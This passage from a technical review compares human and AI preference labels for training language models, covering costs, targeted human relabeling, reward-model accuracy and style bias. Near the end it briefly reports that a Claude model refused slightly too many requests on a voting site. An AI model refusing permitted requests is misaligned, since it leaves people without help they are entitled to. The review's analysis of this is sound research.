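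The Google experiment fits this account in part. Its SFT model for summaries had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the summaries of both later models to the users' own about 80 percent of the time. Because the original training summaries were weak, both kinds of label could improve the model considerably. On dialogue, however, XS improved when trained on its own scores. AI feedback can therefore help even when the judge is no more capable than the model it trains, at least for a small model from 2023.

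Sharma and colleagues didn't test human preference labels, so their results don't show what those labels would add after SFT on a strong model's answers. They warn against assuming that human labels are as dispensable as AI labels. Because people judge answers more easily than they write them, their choices may contain information that the example answers they write lack. GPT-4 could write answers about as good as the ones it preferred, so its preferences had less to add.

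### Spending the same budget on either source

Experiments with equal numbers of human and AI labels don't account for the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked which source gives the better model for the same money. They swapped one dataset for the other and used an LLM judge to evaluate the results.

The researchers assumed that human data cost $1.30 per preference pair, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier dataset. Their synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, including the cost of writing the prompts and answers. About 99 percent of the synthetic cost went on the AI judge, which voted 32 times on every pair. At these prices, a human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summaries. In 2023, Lee and colleagues had estimated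 that labelling alone cost just over 10 times as much with humans as with AI.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers also tested both sources at $200 and $300. They added the $13,000 tier for human data because a few hundred pairs are too few to train on properly.

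The synthetic data came from conversations in which an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote both the user and assistant turns, using a random persona for each conversation. It wrote two candidates for the final answer, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, chose between them. The human data for helpfulness came mainly from HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines. The human data for summaries came from the OpenAI comparisons the Google team had used.

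The researchers trained three open base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. They ran every configuration twice. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b then compared each trained model's answers on 2,048 test prompts with reference answers that people had preferred.

Synthetic data produced most of its gain in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped helping. Between $400 and $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 88 to 79 percent, as the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. All the synthetic examples came from one small model and one judge, so additional ones probably contained little new information.

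Models trained on the human data, HelpSteer3, stayed close to the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. At every budget where the researchers tested both sources, synthetic data matched or beat the human data.

On summaries, human data never matched the best results from synthetic data. Olmo and Llama improved sharply with $13,000 of human data but still fell short. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, and a little human data made it worse. With 230 human pairs, its win rate fell from 41 percent to 20 percent. It took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to get back to 42 percent. With 12,000 pairs it reached 53 percent, well below what a few hundred dollars of synthetic data achieved.

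### What the budgets show

According to the abstract of *Human or Synthetic?*, human data closes the gap on helpfulness at a budget roughly two orders of magnitude (about 100 times) larger than the synthetic one. The budgets tested don't support that figure, because synthetic data did well at $200 to $400, and $13,000 is 33 to 65 times as much.

Even that range may be too high. The researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up at any point between them. If it caught up at $3,000, the ratio would be between 7.5 and 15. The assumed price of human labels matters less. Banerjee and colleagues redrew the curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair, and the conclusions held, but specialist annotators would cost far more than that.

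The helpfulness results look different when compared by number of pairs instead of cost. The $13,000 tier contains 10,000 human pairs, while the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well buys about 20,000 to 39,000 synthetic pairs. For Llama and Qwen, the human dataset came out ahead despite being smaller. Each human pair seems to have been at least as useful as a synthetic one, but nowhere near 130 times as useful, which is roughly the ratio of their prices.

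For summarization, a few hundred dollars buys 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic preference pairs, about as many as in the largest human datasets tested. The synthetic pairs gave better results than human pairs even when the numbers were similar, so their low price can't fully explain their advantage.

The answers in the pairs are a likely cause. OpenAI published its summary comparisons in 2020, using candidate summaries mostly from models of that period, while the synthetic summaries came from a model released in 2024. Because training began with SFT on the chosen answers, the models trained on OpenAI's data learned to imitate much older text. Better labels could not have removed that disadvantage. A cleaner test would have had people label the synthetic pairs and kept everything else the same.

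The evaluation may also have favoured synthetic data. The judge's instructions for summaries put clean formatting and conciseness ahead of accuracy and coverage, and gave no weight to whether a summary captured the poster's tone. Models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens per summary, while those trained on human data averaged 213. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the shorter answers are evidence that length does not explain the advantage of synthetic data. That is reasonable if judges like long answers, but this judge was told to prefer short ones.

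To check the judge, two of the paper's authors each labelled only 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72 percent of the time and the other 76 percent. On summaries, the two authors agreed only 60 percent of the time. A second LLM judge, tested on many more comparisons, agreed with the first on 66 percent of summary comparisons, so a different judge might have given a noticeably different result.

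The models were also small, and the researchers used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. They acknowledge that using a stronger model to write the synthetic data could raise the point at which that data stops helping. Human data might then never overtake it on helpfulness either, or might need a much larger budget to do so.

### When mixing makes things worse

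Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, spending 95 to 99 percent on human data. Because synthetic pairs are so much cheaper, the mixtures for helpfulness still contained more synthetic pairs than human ones. A 95/5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and a 99/1 split buys 9,900 and about 12,700.

For nearly every model and task, mixing human and synthetic data did worse than using the better of the two alone. On summaries, Llama's win rates were 52 to 56 percent with mixed data, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for the best synthetic result. By the definition used here, the human data contributed −16 to −20 points.

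Much of that loss probably reflects the older summaries in the human data. The training may also have gone wrong. The mixed-data model's summaries averaged 37 tokens, far fewer than those from models trained on either source alone. Mixing the two sources would ordinarily produce a length in between.

Other methods of mixing can do better. *DeDPO* (2026) describes a bias-corrected form of DPO for image generators. With the same number of labels, the corrected method consistently did better than plain mixing of human and synthetic preferences. With 25 percent human and 75 percent synthetic labels, it roughly matched training on human labels alone. Image generation differs from writing, but the result suggests that the failure in *Human or Synthetic?* may come from how the researchers combined the data. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of carefully chosen human data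 would help more.

### When human data is weak

Training on one human dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), left all three base models below the untrained baseline. The preferences in SHP are inferred from Reddit scores, with a comment counted as preferred if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. Restricting the data to four suitable forums and keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores did not fix the problem.

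SHP's preference labels come from Reddit scores, which can reflect a joke or an early position in the thread as well as helpfulness. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that these labels are the problem. The answers may be part of the problem too, because they are forum comments, and SFT on them teaches a model to write like a forum user. In the Google experiment, Lee and colleagues tried SHP with both its original labels and AI labels, and after adjusting for length, neither produced a meaningful improvement over SFT. If the labels had been the only problem, replacing them should have helped.

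Anthropic's human comparisons gave results between those of HelpSteer3 and SHP, even though the test prompts came from the same collection. The choice of human dataset could therefore change whether human or synthetic data appears better, and a researcher who tested only SHP would have concluded that human feedback is harmful.

### Learning without a preference judge

If the answers matter so much, a developer may not need a judge at all. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from the answers of a small model and an even smaller one, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. No person or language model compared the two answers. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even when both are worse than what it already writes.

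A toy experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and it barely changed when both answers had three headings. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered it to 4.4, because imitation moves a model towards the example. Preference training moves a model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, and can move it well past both.

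The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. In the original recipe, strong models with up to 72 billion parameters answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the Tülu model scored 57.2 before preference training, about the same as Qwen 3B. It reached 63.4 with the Qwen pairs and 63.0 with the original data. It still gained two points when the chosen answers came from the 1.5B model, which had scored 11 points below it.

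This is a dataset swap, since the answers changed as well as the labels. Geng and colleagues also ran a label swap, in which GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the larger model is better" on 80.5 percent of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for training on the rule's labels. Changing nearly a fifth of the labels barely changed the average, although results differed on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge.

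The labels still have to favor the better answer on the whole. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B Llama model, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2 instead.

The researchers built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the gap in quality between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer Qwen 72B's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, possibly because the rejected answers were also much better than its own, so training may have taught it to avoid good writing.

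Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for a simple classifier. Picture the correct rule, the student and two teachers as arrows in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends on how closely its arrow lines up with the correct one, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Call this cosine s for the student, c for the better teacher and r for the worse one. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and it helps when

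(c − r) × (1 − s²) > s × overlap

The left side is the useful signal. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. It is usually close to zero when there are many dimensions, because unrelated errors rarely align.

With s = 0.8, c = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the student is right about 80 percent of the time and the teachers about 67 and 60 percent. The signal is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so the student can learn from two teachers that are both less accurate than it is. If the student's cosine rises to 0.95 (about 90 percent accuracy), the signal from the same teachers falls to about 0.02, and a smaller overlap is enough to cancel the signal. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows only that the effect is possible.

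If simply preferring the larger model's answer can match GPT-4o's labels on these benchmarks, it isn't surprising that human and AI labels often tie too. Both usually favour the more capable model's answer, and that preference may be most of what the student model needs. A tie doesn't show that human and AI labels carry the same information, because the benchmarks may not measure the effect of anything else in the labels.

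The size rule also works only when one answer comes from a clearly better model. It can't rank two answers from the same model, or two competent answers that differ in tone or values. Geng and colleagues did not test whether people would like the two models equally well, because 10 of the 11 benchmarks check answers automatically and AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge.

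## Does adding some human labels to AI labels help?

AI labels are much more likely to be wrong on some pairs than on others. Instead of adding human labels at random, several methods try to send people mainly the pairs that the AI is likely to have mislabeled.

### Which pairs are worth sending to a person?

The earlier worked example shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. In it, 15 percent of pairs are misleading. The judge is right on 95 percent of ordinary pairs but only 10 percent of misleading ones, while an annotator is right on 70 percent of each kind. The judge therefore mislabels about 1,775 of every 10,000 pairs.

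Suppose one annotator relabels 1,000 of these pairs. If the pairs are chosen at random, the annotator mislabels about 300 of them, while the judge mislabeled about 178, so the dataset gets worse. If all 1,000 are misleading pairs, the annotator mislabels 300, while the judge mislabeled 900, and the number of wrong labels in the dataset falls by a third.

The value of a human label is the annotator's chance of being right minus the judge's, which is +60 points for a misleading pair and −25 for an ordinary one. A batch breaks even when about 29 percent of its pairs are misleading, so a selection method only has to double their share. In the earlier case where annotators share some of the judge's bias, they are right on 30 percent of misleading pairs and 77 percent of ordinary ones. The values are then +20 and −18 points, and the break-even share rises to 47 percent.

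The developer still has to find the misleading pairs. Asking the judge for its confidence doesn't help much, because it gives the same wrong answer on these pairs nine times in ten.

### Finding errors with a reward model

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels learns the patterns that hold across most of them. The researchers then use the reward model to score the same pairs and subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's.

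A large positive difference means the label fits the general pattern. A difference near zero means the reward model scores the two answers about the same, and a negative one means it scores the other answer higher. With differences of +5, −0.5 and −5, for example, the method might keep the first label, send the second pair to a person and reverse the third label without human review.

A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the AI labels that fit the pattern best, with many of the doubtful pairs left out. Each human label appears four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. This cycle repeats on a random quarter of the dataset. The last reward model relabels the full dataset, which is then used for DPO.

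The experiments used Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers (161,000 pairs) and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries (93,000 pairs). Humans labeled 6 percent of the first set (about 9,700 pairs) and 7 percent of the second (about 6,500). Each trained model was a version of Qwen2.5-3B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
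|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and 6–7% human, random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and 6–7% human, targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Targeted human labels added 8.9 points to AI labels on chatbot answers and 3.1 on summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, a difference of less than about 2.2 points between two rows could easily be chance. This includes the 0.6 points that random human labels added on summaries, and it makes the targeted method's lead over all-human labels doubtful. When the weaker GPT-4o mini labelled the summaries, targeted human labels added 6 points, presumably because its labels contained more errors to correct.

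Two ablations by Xu and colleagues help separate the effect of the human labels from that of the rest of the procedure. Accuracy here is how often the reward model agreed with the human label on new pairs. On chatbot answers, five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.7 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the full method. Five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs, reached only 75.8 percent. The human labels were necessary for the large gain, but adding them without those other steps did almost nothing.

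Most of the improvement came from pairs no person had checked. In the main run on chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. Correcting 6 percent of the labels could alone have raised it by at most 6 points, so the reward model must have generalized from the human labels to many other pairs.

### How human were the labels?

Xu and colleagues used the human labels that came with the datasets instead of collecting new ones. They trained a reward model on all of these labels, then reversed the ones that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25 percent of the labels for chatbot answers and 20 percent for summaries. They used the corrected labels as the "human" labels in every comparison. They defend the correction on the grounds that it produced better models, as the last two rows of the table show.

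The correction probably makes the method look more efficient than it is. The 9,700 corrected labels reflect what a reward model learned from all 161,000 original ones, so they contain more information than 9,700 fresh labels would. They are also easier to learn, because a reward model has already removed the labels that didn't fit. In the Google experiment, reward models trained on human labels predicted new ones correctly 72 to 79 percent of the time, while the final reward models here were correct about 90 percent of the time.

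On chatbot answers, the model trained only on people's original labels scored just 1.8 points higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's labels, and on summaries it scored 0.2 points higher. These near-ties are consistent with the earlier label swaps. The effect of adding a few thousand uncorrected human labels to AI labels is unknown.

The method can also miss errors caused by the judge's bias toward long answers. The reward model picks up the same bias, so it gives misleading pairs large positive differences, which make their labels look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, amounting to less than 0.1 percent of the data. This check would expose a judge that had misunderstood the task, but it could miss a bias affecting 15 percent of pairs, because people would still agree with the judge fairly often.

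### Using human labels to find a reward model's weak spots

Testing a reward model on human labels reveals its systematic errors. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used such tests to build a large dataset at the company Skywork AI. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them containing text written by language models.

In the first stage, people labelled a relatively small "gold" set and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, they then searched the unlabelled pool for similar pairs. They took up to eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer. If it had chosen correctly, the limit was eight times one minus its confidence, rounded up, which gave four pairs at 60 percent confidence and one at 95 percent.

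Several language models then voted on the new pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels, as examples of how people had decided comparable cases. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage processed the rest of the 40 million pairs without human involvement. The researchers kept an existing label when the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise had the judges decide. They also trained a separate reward model on only the gold labels and used it as a further check on existing labels. People who reviewed samples of the results agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92 percent of those the models had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71 and 60 percent.

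About 26 million pairs remained. Humans had fully checked fewer than 500,000 of them, and the true number may be much lower, since the team reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, or about 100,000 in total. At the stated $0.10 to $0.70 each, those annotations would have cost $10,000 to $70,000.

### What happens without the human annotation?

Liu and colleagues tested the first stage without human guidance, using an early version of the dataset. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on uncurated data averaged 72.2 on a set of reward-model benchmarks. The average was 74.2 with curation by language models and a reward model alone, and 79.0 with human guidance. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised these two averages to 74.5 and 83.0.

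Human guidance therefore added 4.8 points in one version and 8.5 in the other. The comparison may understate its value, because the version without human guidance still used pairs that the human-guided search had collected. However, better judges might narrow the gap. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models on a large scale.

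The annotators had a lot of help from AI. They could consult search engines and language models such as GPT-4o and Claude, and language models had written notes on what to look for in each pair. For many factual or technical pairs, a language model had already checked the answers. Liu and colleagues count this as human annotation because the annotators made the final decision.

Another ablation measured how much the help given to annotators mattered. The reward model scored 71.0 before any new data. Adding labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also had the AI-written notes, and to 74.2 when they had the notes, the tools and the full instructions. Each set of labels covered a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain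 from unaided annotators is too small to distinguish from zero. The larger gains came from people working with language models, so they overstate the value of human judgment by itself.

The researchers also relabelled the gold set using different methods and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones. They separated objective pairs, such as factual questions and code, from subjective ones.

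| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These percentages measure agreement with gold labels that people produced using language models, not accuracy in the usual sense. A method that combines people and language models therefore has an advantage. The examples in the last row also came from the gold set itself. Still, unaided people matched the gold labels more often than language models alone did, by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones.

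Comparing the finished reward model with the judges supports the same conclusion. All the judge models voting together scored higher than the best Skywork reward model on a test of objectively correct answers, 89.6 percent to 87.2. The reward model scored higher on matching the votes of Chatbot Arena users, 79.8 percent to 75.7. If human guidance explains that lead, it helps mainly in predicting what people like.

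### Training the judge itself

Showing a judge human examples changes its labels without changing the model. A developer can also train the judge on the labels, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) did in *Generative Reward Models*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write its reasoning about each pair before choosing an answer. They then used DPO to make reasoning more likely if it led to the dataset's label and less likely if it led to the other answer.

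In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark," and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred the longer list because it was more detailed, while the trained judge accounted for the user's request for two species.

On new pairs from the same dataset, training raised the judge's accuracy from about 68 to 74 percent, roughly the level of an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 81.9 percent, and the trained judge did better than the reward models that didn't write out their reasoning. In a second experiment, a judge trained on problems in mathematics, code and logic improved greatly at those but fell from 78 to 75 percent on the other parts of RewardBench, so training a judge on a narrow set of labels can make it slightly worse elsewhere.

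Mahan and colleagues present their method as a way to combine human and AI feedback, but the labels in the first experiment were AI judgments from UltraFeedback. The result shows that preference labels can improve a judge, but not how much human labels would. If human labels have a similar effect, that effect would count toward their total contribution rather than their direct one.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes two ways to use human annotations to teach AI agents to handle private information. In one, an AI judge is given what annotators wrote about two reference answers to the same prompt. This gives the judge more specific guidance than the other method, but people have to annotate every training prompt. In the other, a reward model is trained on all the annotations and then scores new answers without being given any, so it can be used on prompts that nobody has annotated.

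### Does a better reward model give a better language model?

Most of the evidence from Skywork and *Generative Reward Models* concerns how well a reward model or judge predicts labels. A language model trained with a better predictor may not improve as much as the predictor did, or at all. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had users compare them on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training.

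One reason is that accuracy is an average over pairs, while training favors the answers with the highest scores. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers contain a particular flaw, and the reward model scores those answers above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. Only about 4 percent of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so the reward model's accuracy is 96 percent. But if it picks the best of 32 answers, it has a 48 percent chance of picking a flawed one, because that is the chance that at least one of the 32 is flawed. Reinforcement learning can raise that chance by making the flaw more common.

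Frick and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which reward models chose from up to 32 answers to problems with checkable solutions. On a set of programming problems, many reward models made worse choices once the number of answers grew large enough. Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. The reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct answer in 73 percent of pairs from a mathematics test but only 44 percent of pairs from the programming test.

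Conversely, a less accurate reward model can do no harm. If it ranks two bad answers in the wrong order, but the language model almost never writes either one, the mistake barely affects training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly argues that reward errors affect training in different ways and that not every error should be treated as harmful. This may help explain the Google result, in which reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well but produced equally good language models.

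Skywork's researchers collected some direct evidence by training language models with four reward models and comparing the resulting models on four benchmarks of chatbot answers.

| Reward model | Average reward-model score | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen2.5 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
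| Skywork-V2, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better language models here, and the older 8B reward model left Llama worse than SFT alone. From the third row down, each point of reward-model score went with roughly 0.2 to 0.6 more points in the language model's score. At that rate, the 8.5 points from human guidance would add about 1.5 to 5 points to a finished model's score. This is a rough guess, since the reward models also differed in size and base model, and none of them was a version of Skywork-V2 built without human labels.

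### Newer tests of small human samples

Studies from 2026 try to use even fewer human labels, but they rarely compare AI labels alone with a mix of AI and human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a few labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, and then uses the probe to label a larger dataset. The full dataset had 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's comparisons, about 100 times as many as the probe needed. In a small human evaluation, the model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on all 50,000 original labels when both used IPO, a method related to DPO. With DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels did worse than the one trained on the full set, but better than one trained on random labels.

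A few hundred human labels can help a lot, but how much depends on the training method. The evaluation compared the probe's labels only with the original labels and random ones, so it doesn't show whether the probe's labels would be better than those from a good LLM judge.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests ways of choosing which answers to compare, using a large language model instead of human annotators to reduce cost. The results can show which method selects the most useful pairs for that model to label. People make different mistakes than the model does, so the best pairs for them to label may be different.

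Unlike correcting a judge's labels, measuring its bias usually requires a random sample of pairs. *Metric Match* (2026) instead proposes using scores from several AI judges to help choose a small set of texts for people to label, to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human scores.

### Why targeting can work when mixing fails

In the mixtures that failed, human labels went to pairs regardless of whether the AI label was likely to be wrong, so many of the human labels could only confirm a correct label or introduce a new error. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness when they chose pairs for human labeling at random. The human labels then added 3.3 points on chatbot answers and almost nothing on summaries.

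The weight given to human labels also matters. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing human and synthetic pairs may dilute the better source, and their helpfulness mixtures contained more synthetic pairs than human ones. In *RLTHF*, repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI labels prevented much of this dilution.

The mixtures also combined different answers, including much older summaries from the human data, whereas *RLTHF* changed only the labels on a fixed set of pairs. Human labels can therefore improve a set of AI labels even when adding a whole human dataset makes the trained model worse.

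## Does human preference data mainly change style?

Human guidance mainly helped Skywork's reward model predict what people like, while AI judges voting together were better at identifying objectively correct answers. This fits an old criticism of RLHF, that it is "just style transfer" and changes little of the content of a model's answers.

The criticism combines three claims. The first is that human labels mostly record style, because people pick the answer that reads better. The second is that preference training mostly changes style, whether people or language models supply the labels. The third, and strongest, is that human labels add only style to what a model already learns from AI labels. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, annotators might judge accuracy carefully, but training could still mostly make answers longer if length is easier for a reward model to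 learn than accuracy.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Human labels mostly record style | How far people's choices change when only the style of an answer changes, and when only its content does |
| Preference training mostly changes style | The accuracy, safety and style of a model before and after training, for several sources of labels |
| Human labels add only style to AI labels | Two models trained alike, one on AI labels and one on AI and human labels, that differ only in style |

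Style here means the way an answer presents its content, including formatting, tone and confidence. As a rough test, two answers differ only in style if an editor could turn one into the other without adding or removing a claim. Differences in length are harder to classify. In an example from a lecture by Lambert, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, one answer is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer, but the label is the same whether they chose it for the extra facts or because it looks more complete.

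### Lambert's view in 2023 and 2026

Lambert set out a version of the style view in *How RLHF actually works*, a 2023 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He had labelled batches of preference data himself and found the work very hard. An annotator reads two coherent, multi-paragraph answers and picks the better one, "normally based on style". Developers ask for fact-checking on only part of the data, if any, so annotators often judge by instinct whether a date is right. But they easily notice odd formatting, repeated phrases and an annoying manner.

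From this he concluded that RLHF is a kind of style transfer that also filters out harmful topics and removes some minor faults. He did not think it corrected subtle factual errors or gave a model new abilities, such as coding. He still considered preference data the most important part of making models that people love.

In a later Interconnects essay, *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert connected preference training's reputation as "just style transfer" with the idea that it teaches a model to choose among things it can already do. He expected exploration, in which the model writes new answers during training, to matter far more.

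By January 2026, Lambert was calling RLHF the "finishing touch" that improves a model's organization, style and tone, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *State of AI in 2026*. But he added that style is closely linked to how a model solves a problem, so RLHF can still improve its mathematics. Training on problems with checkable answers improves mathematics more directly, and results keep improving as developers use more computation. Lambert knows of no similar scaling law for RLHF.

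The other guest, the researcher Sebastian Raschka, explained why preference training might stop helping. It teaches a model the average of many people's preferences, and once the model has learned that average, he said, there is no reason to continue "because it's just a style". But his own example suggests that preferences can also be about content. Relatives who ask him which laptop to buy may care about battery life and storage, while AI researchers care about memory and computing power, so the right laptop to recommend is different for each group.

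Lambert and Raschka have a lot of experience training language models, but their views are practitioners' impressions and don't show how much of a preference label reflects style.

### What do people's choices record?

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* provides more direct evidence. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same answers for ten types of error. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

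Refusing a reasonable request lowered people's scores most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered them much less. Six of the ten error types had some effect, and the other four were too rare to judge. The scores therefore reflected content, although people gave surprisingly little weight to whether an answer was true.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

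| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' marks made the assertive answers look the most accurate, but the authors' checks suggest they were the least accurate. The authors checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the true order is uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. However, the error rate based on the crowdworkers' marks was 22 points below the authors' figure for assertive answers and only 5 points below it for cautious ones, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

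So style can influence a label even when the annotator is trying to judge accuracy. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google but still trusted confident answers too much. Telling annotators to ignore tone may not help if they don't realise it affects them.

Instructions can change how much style affects human labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, annotators who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely. A developer can therefore probably reduce the effect of style by asking annotators to check for specific errors first.

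Experts and language models may have similar trouble. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

Length predicts people's choices only slightly better than guessing in WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to open questions. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer would match 55.7 percent of the human labels, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

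### Style and votes on Arena

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked surprisingly high on the voting site Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) offered style as an explanation. The ranking changed when the analysis controlled for answer length and Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS concluded that style had a strong effect.

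A hypothetical example shows how such a control works. Suppose model A beats model B in 62 percent of votes when A's answer is much longer, but in only 48 percent when the answers are equally long. If A's answer is much longer in three quarters of the votes and equally long in the rest, A wins 58.5 percent overall and ranks above B. At equal length, A would rank slightly below B.

A regression can make this adjustment for many models at once by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

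P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + w × style difference)

The regression fits the strengths and the weight w that make the recorded votes most probable. In the example, A's strength is 0.08 below B's, and the style term adds 0.57 when A's answer is much longer, so the total is 0.49, which gives the 62 percent. Ranking the models by strength alone shows how they would compare if their answers had the same style. With several style features, such as length and the number of headings, each has its own weight.

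The adjustment can remove too much: if A's longer answers win because they explain more, the regression still attributes the wins to length. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena acknowledged that this analysis was observational and that cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

Refusals create a similar problem. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Lambert looked through published votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He noticed that GPT-4o-mini used lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Voters who mark down a refusal are judging what the model did rather than how it wrote. Refusals are often short, so controlling for length could make some of the dislike of refusals look like a dislike of short answers.

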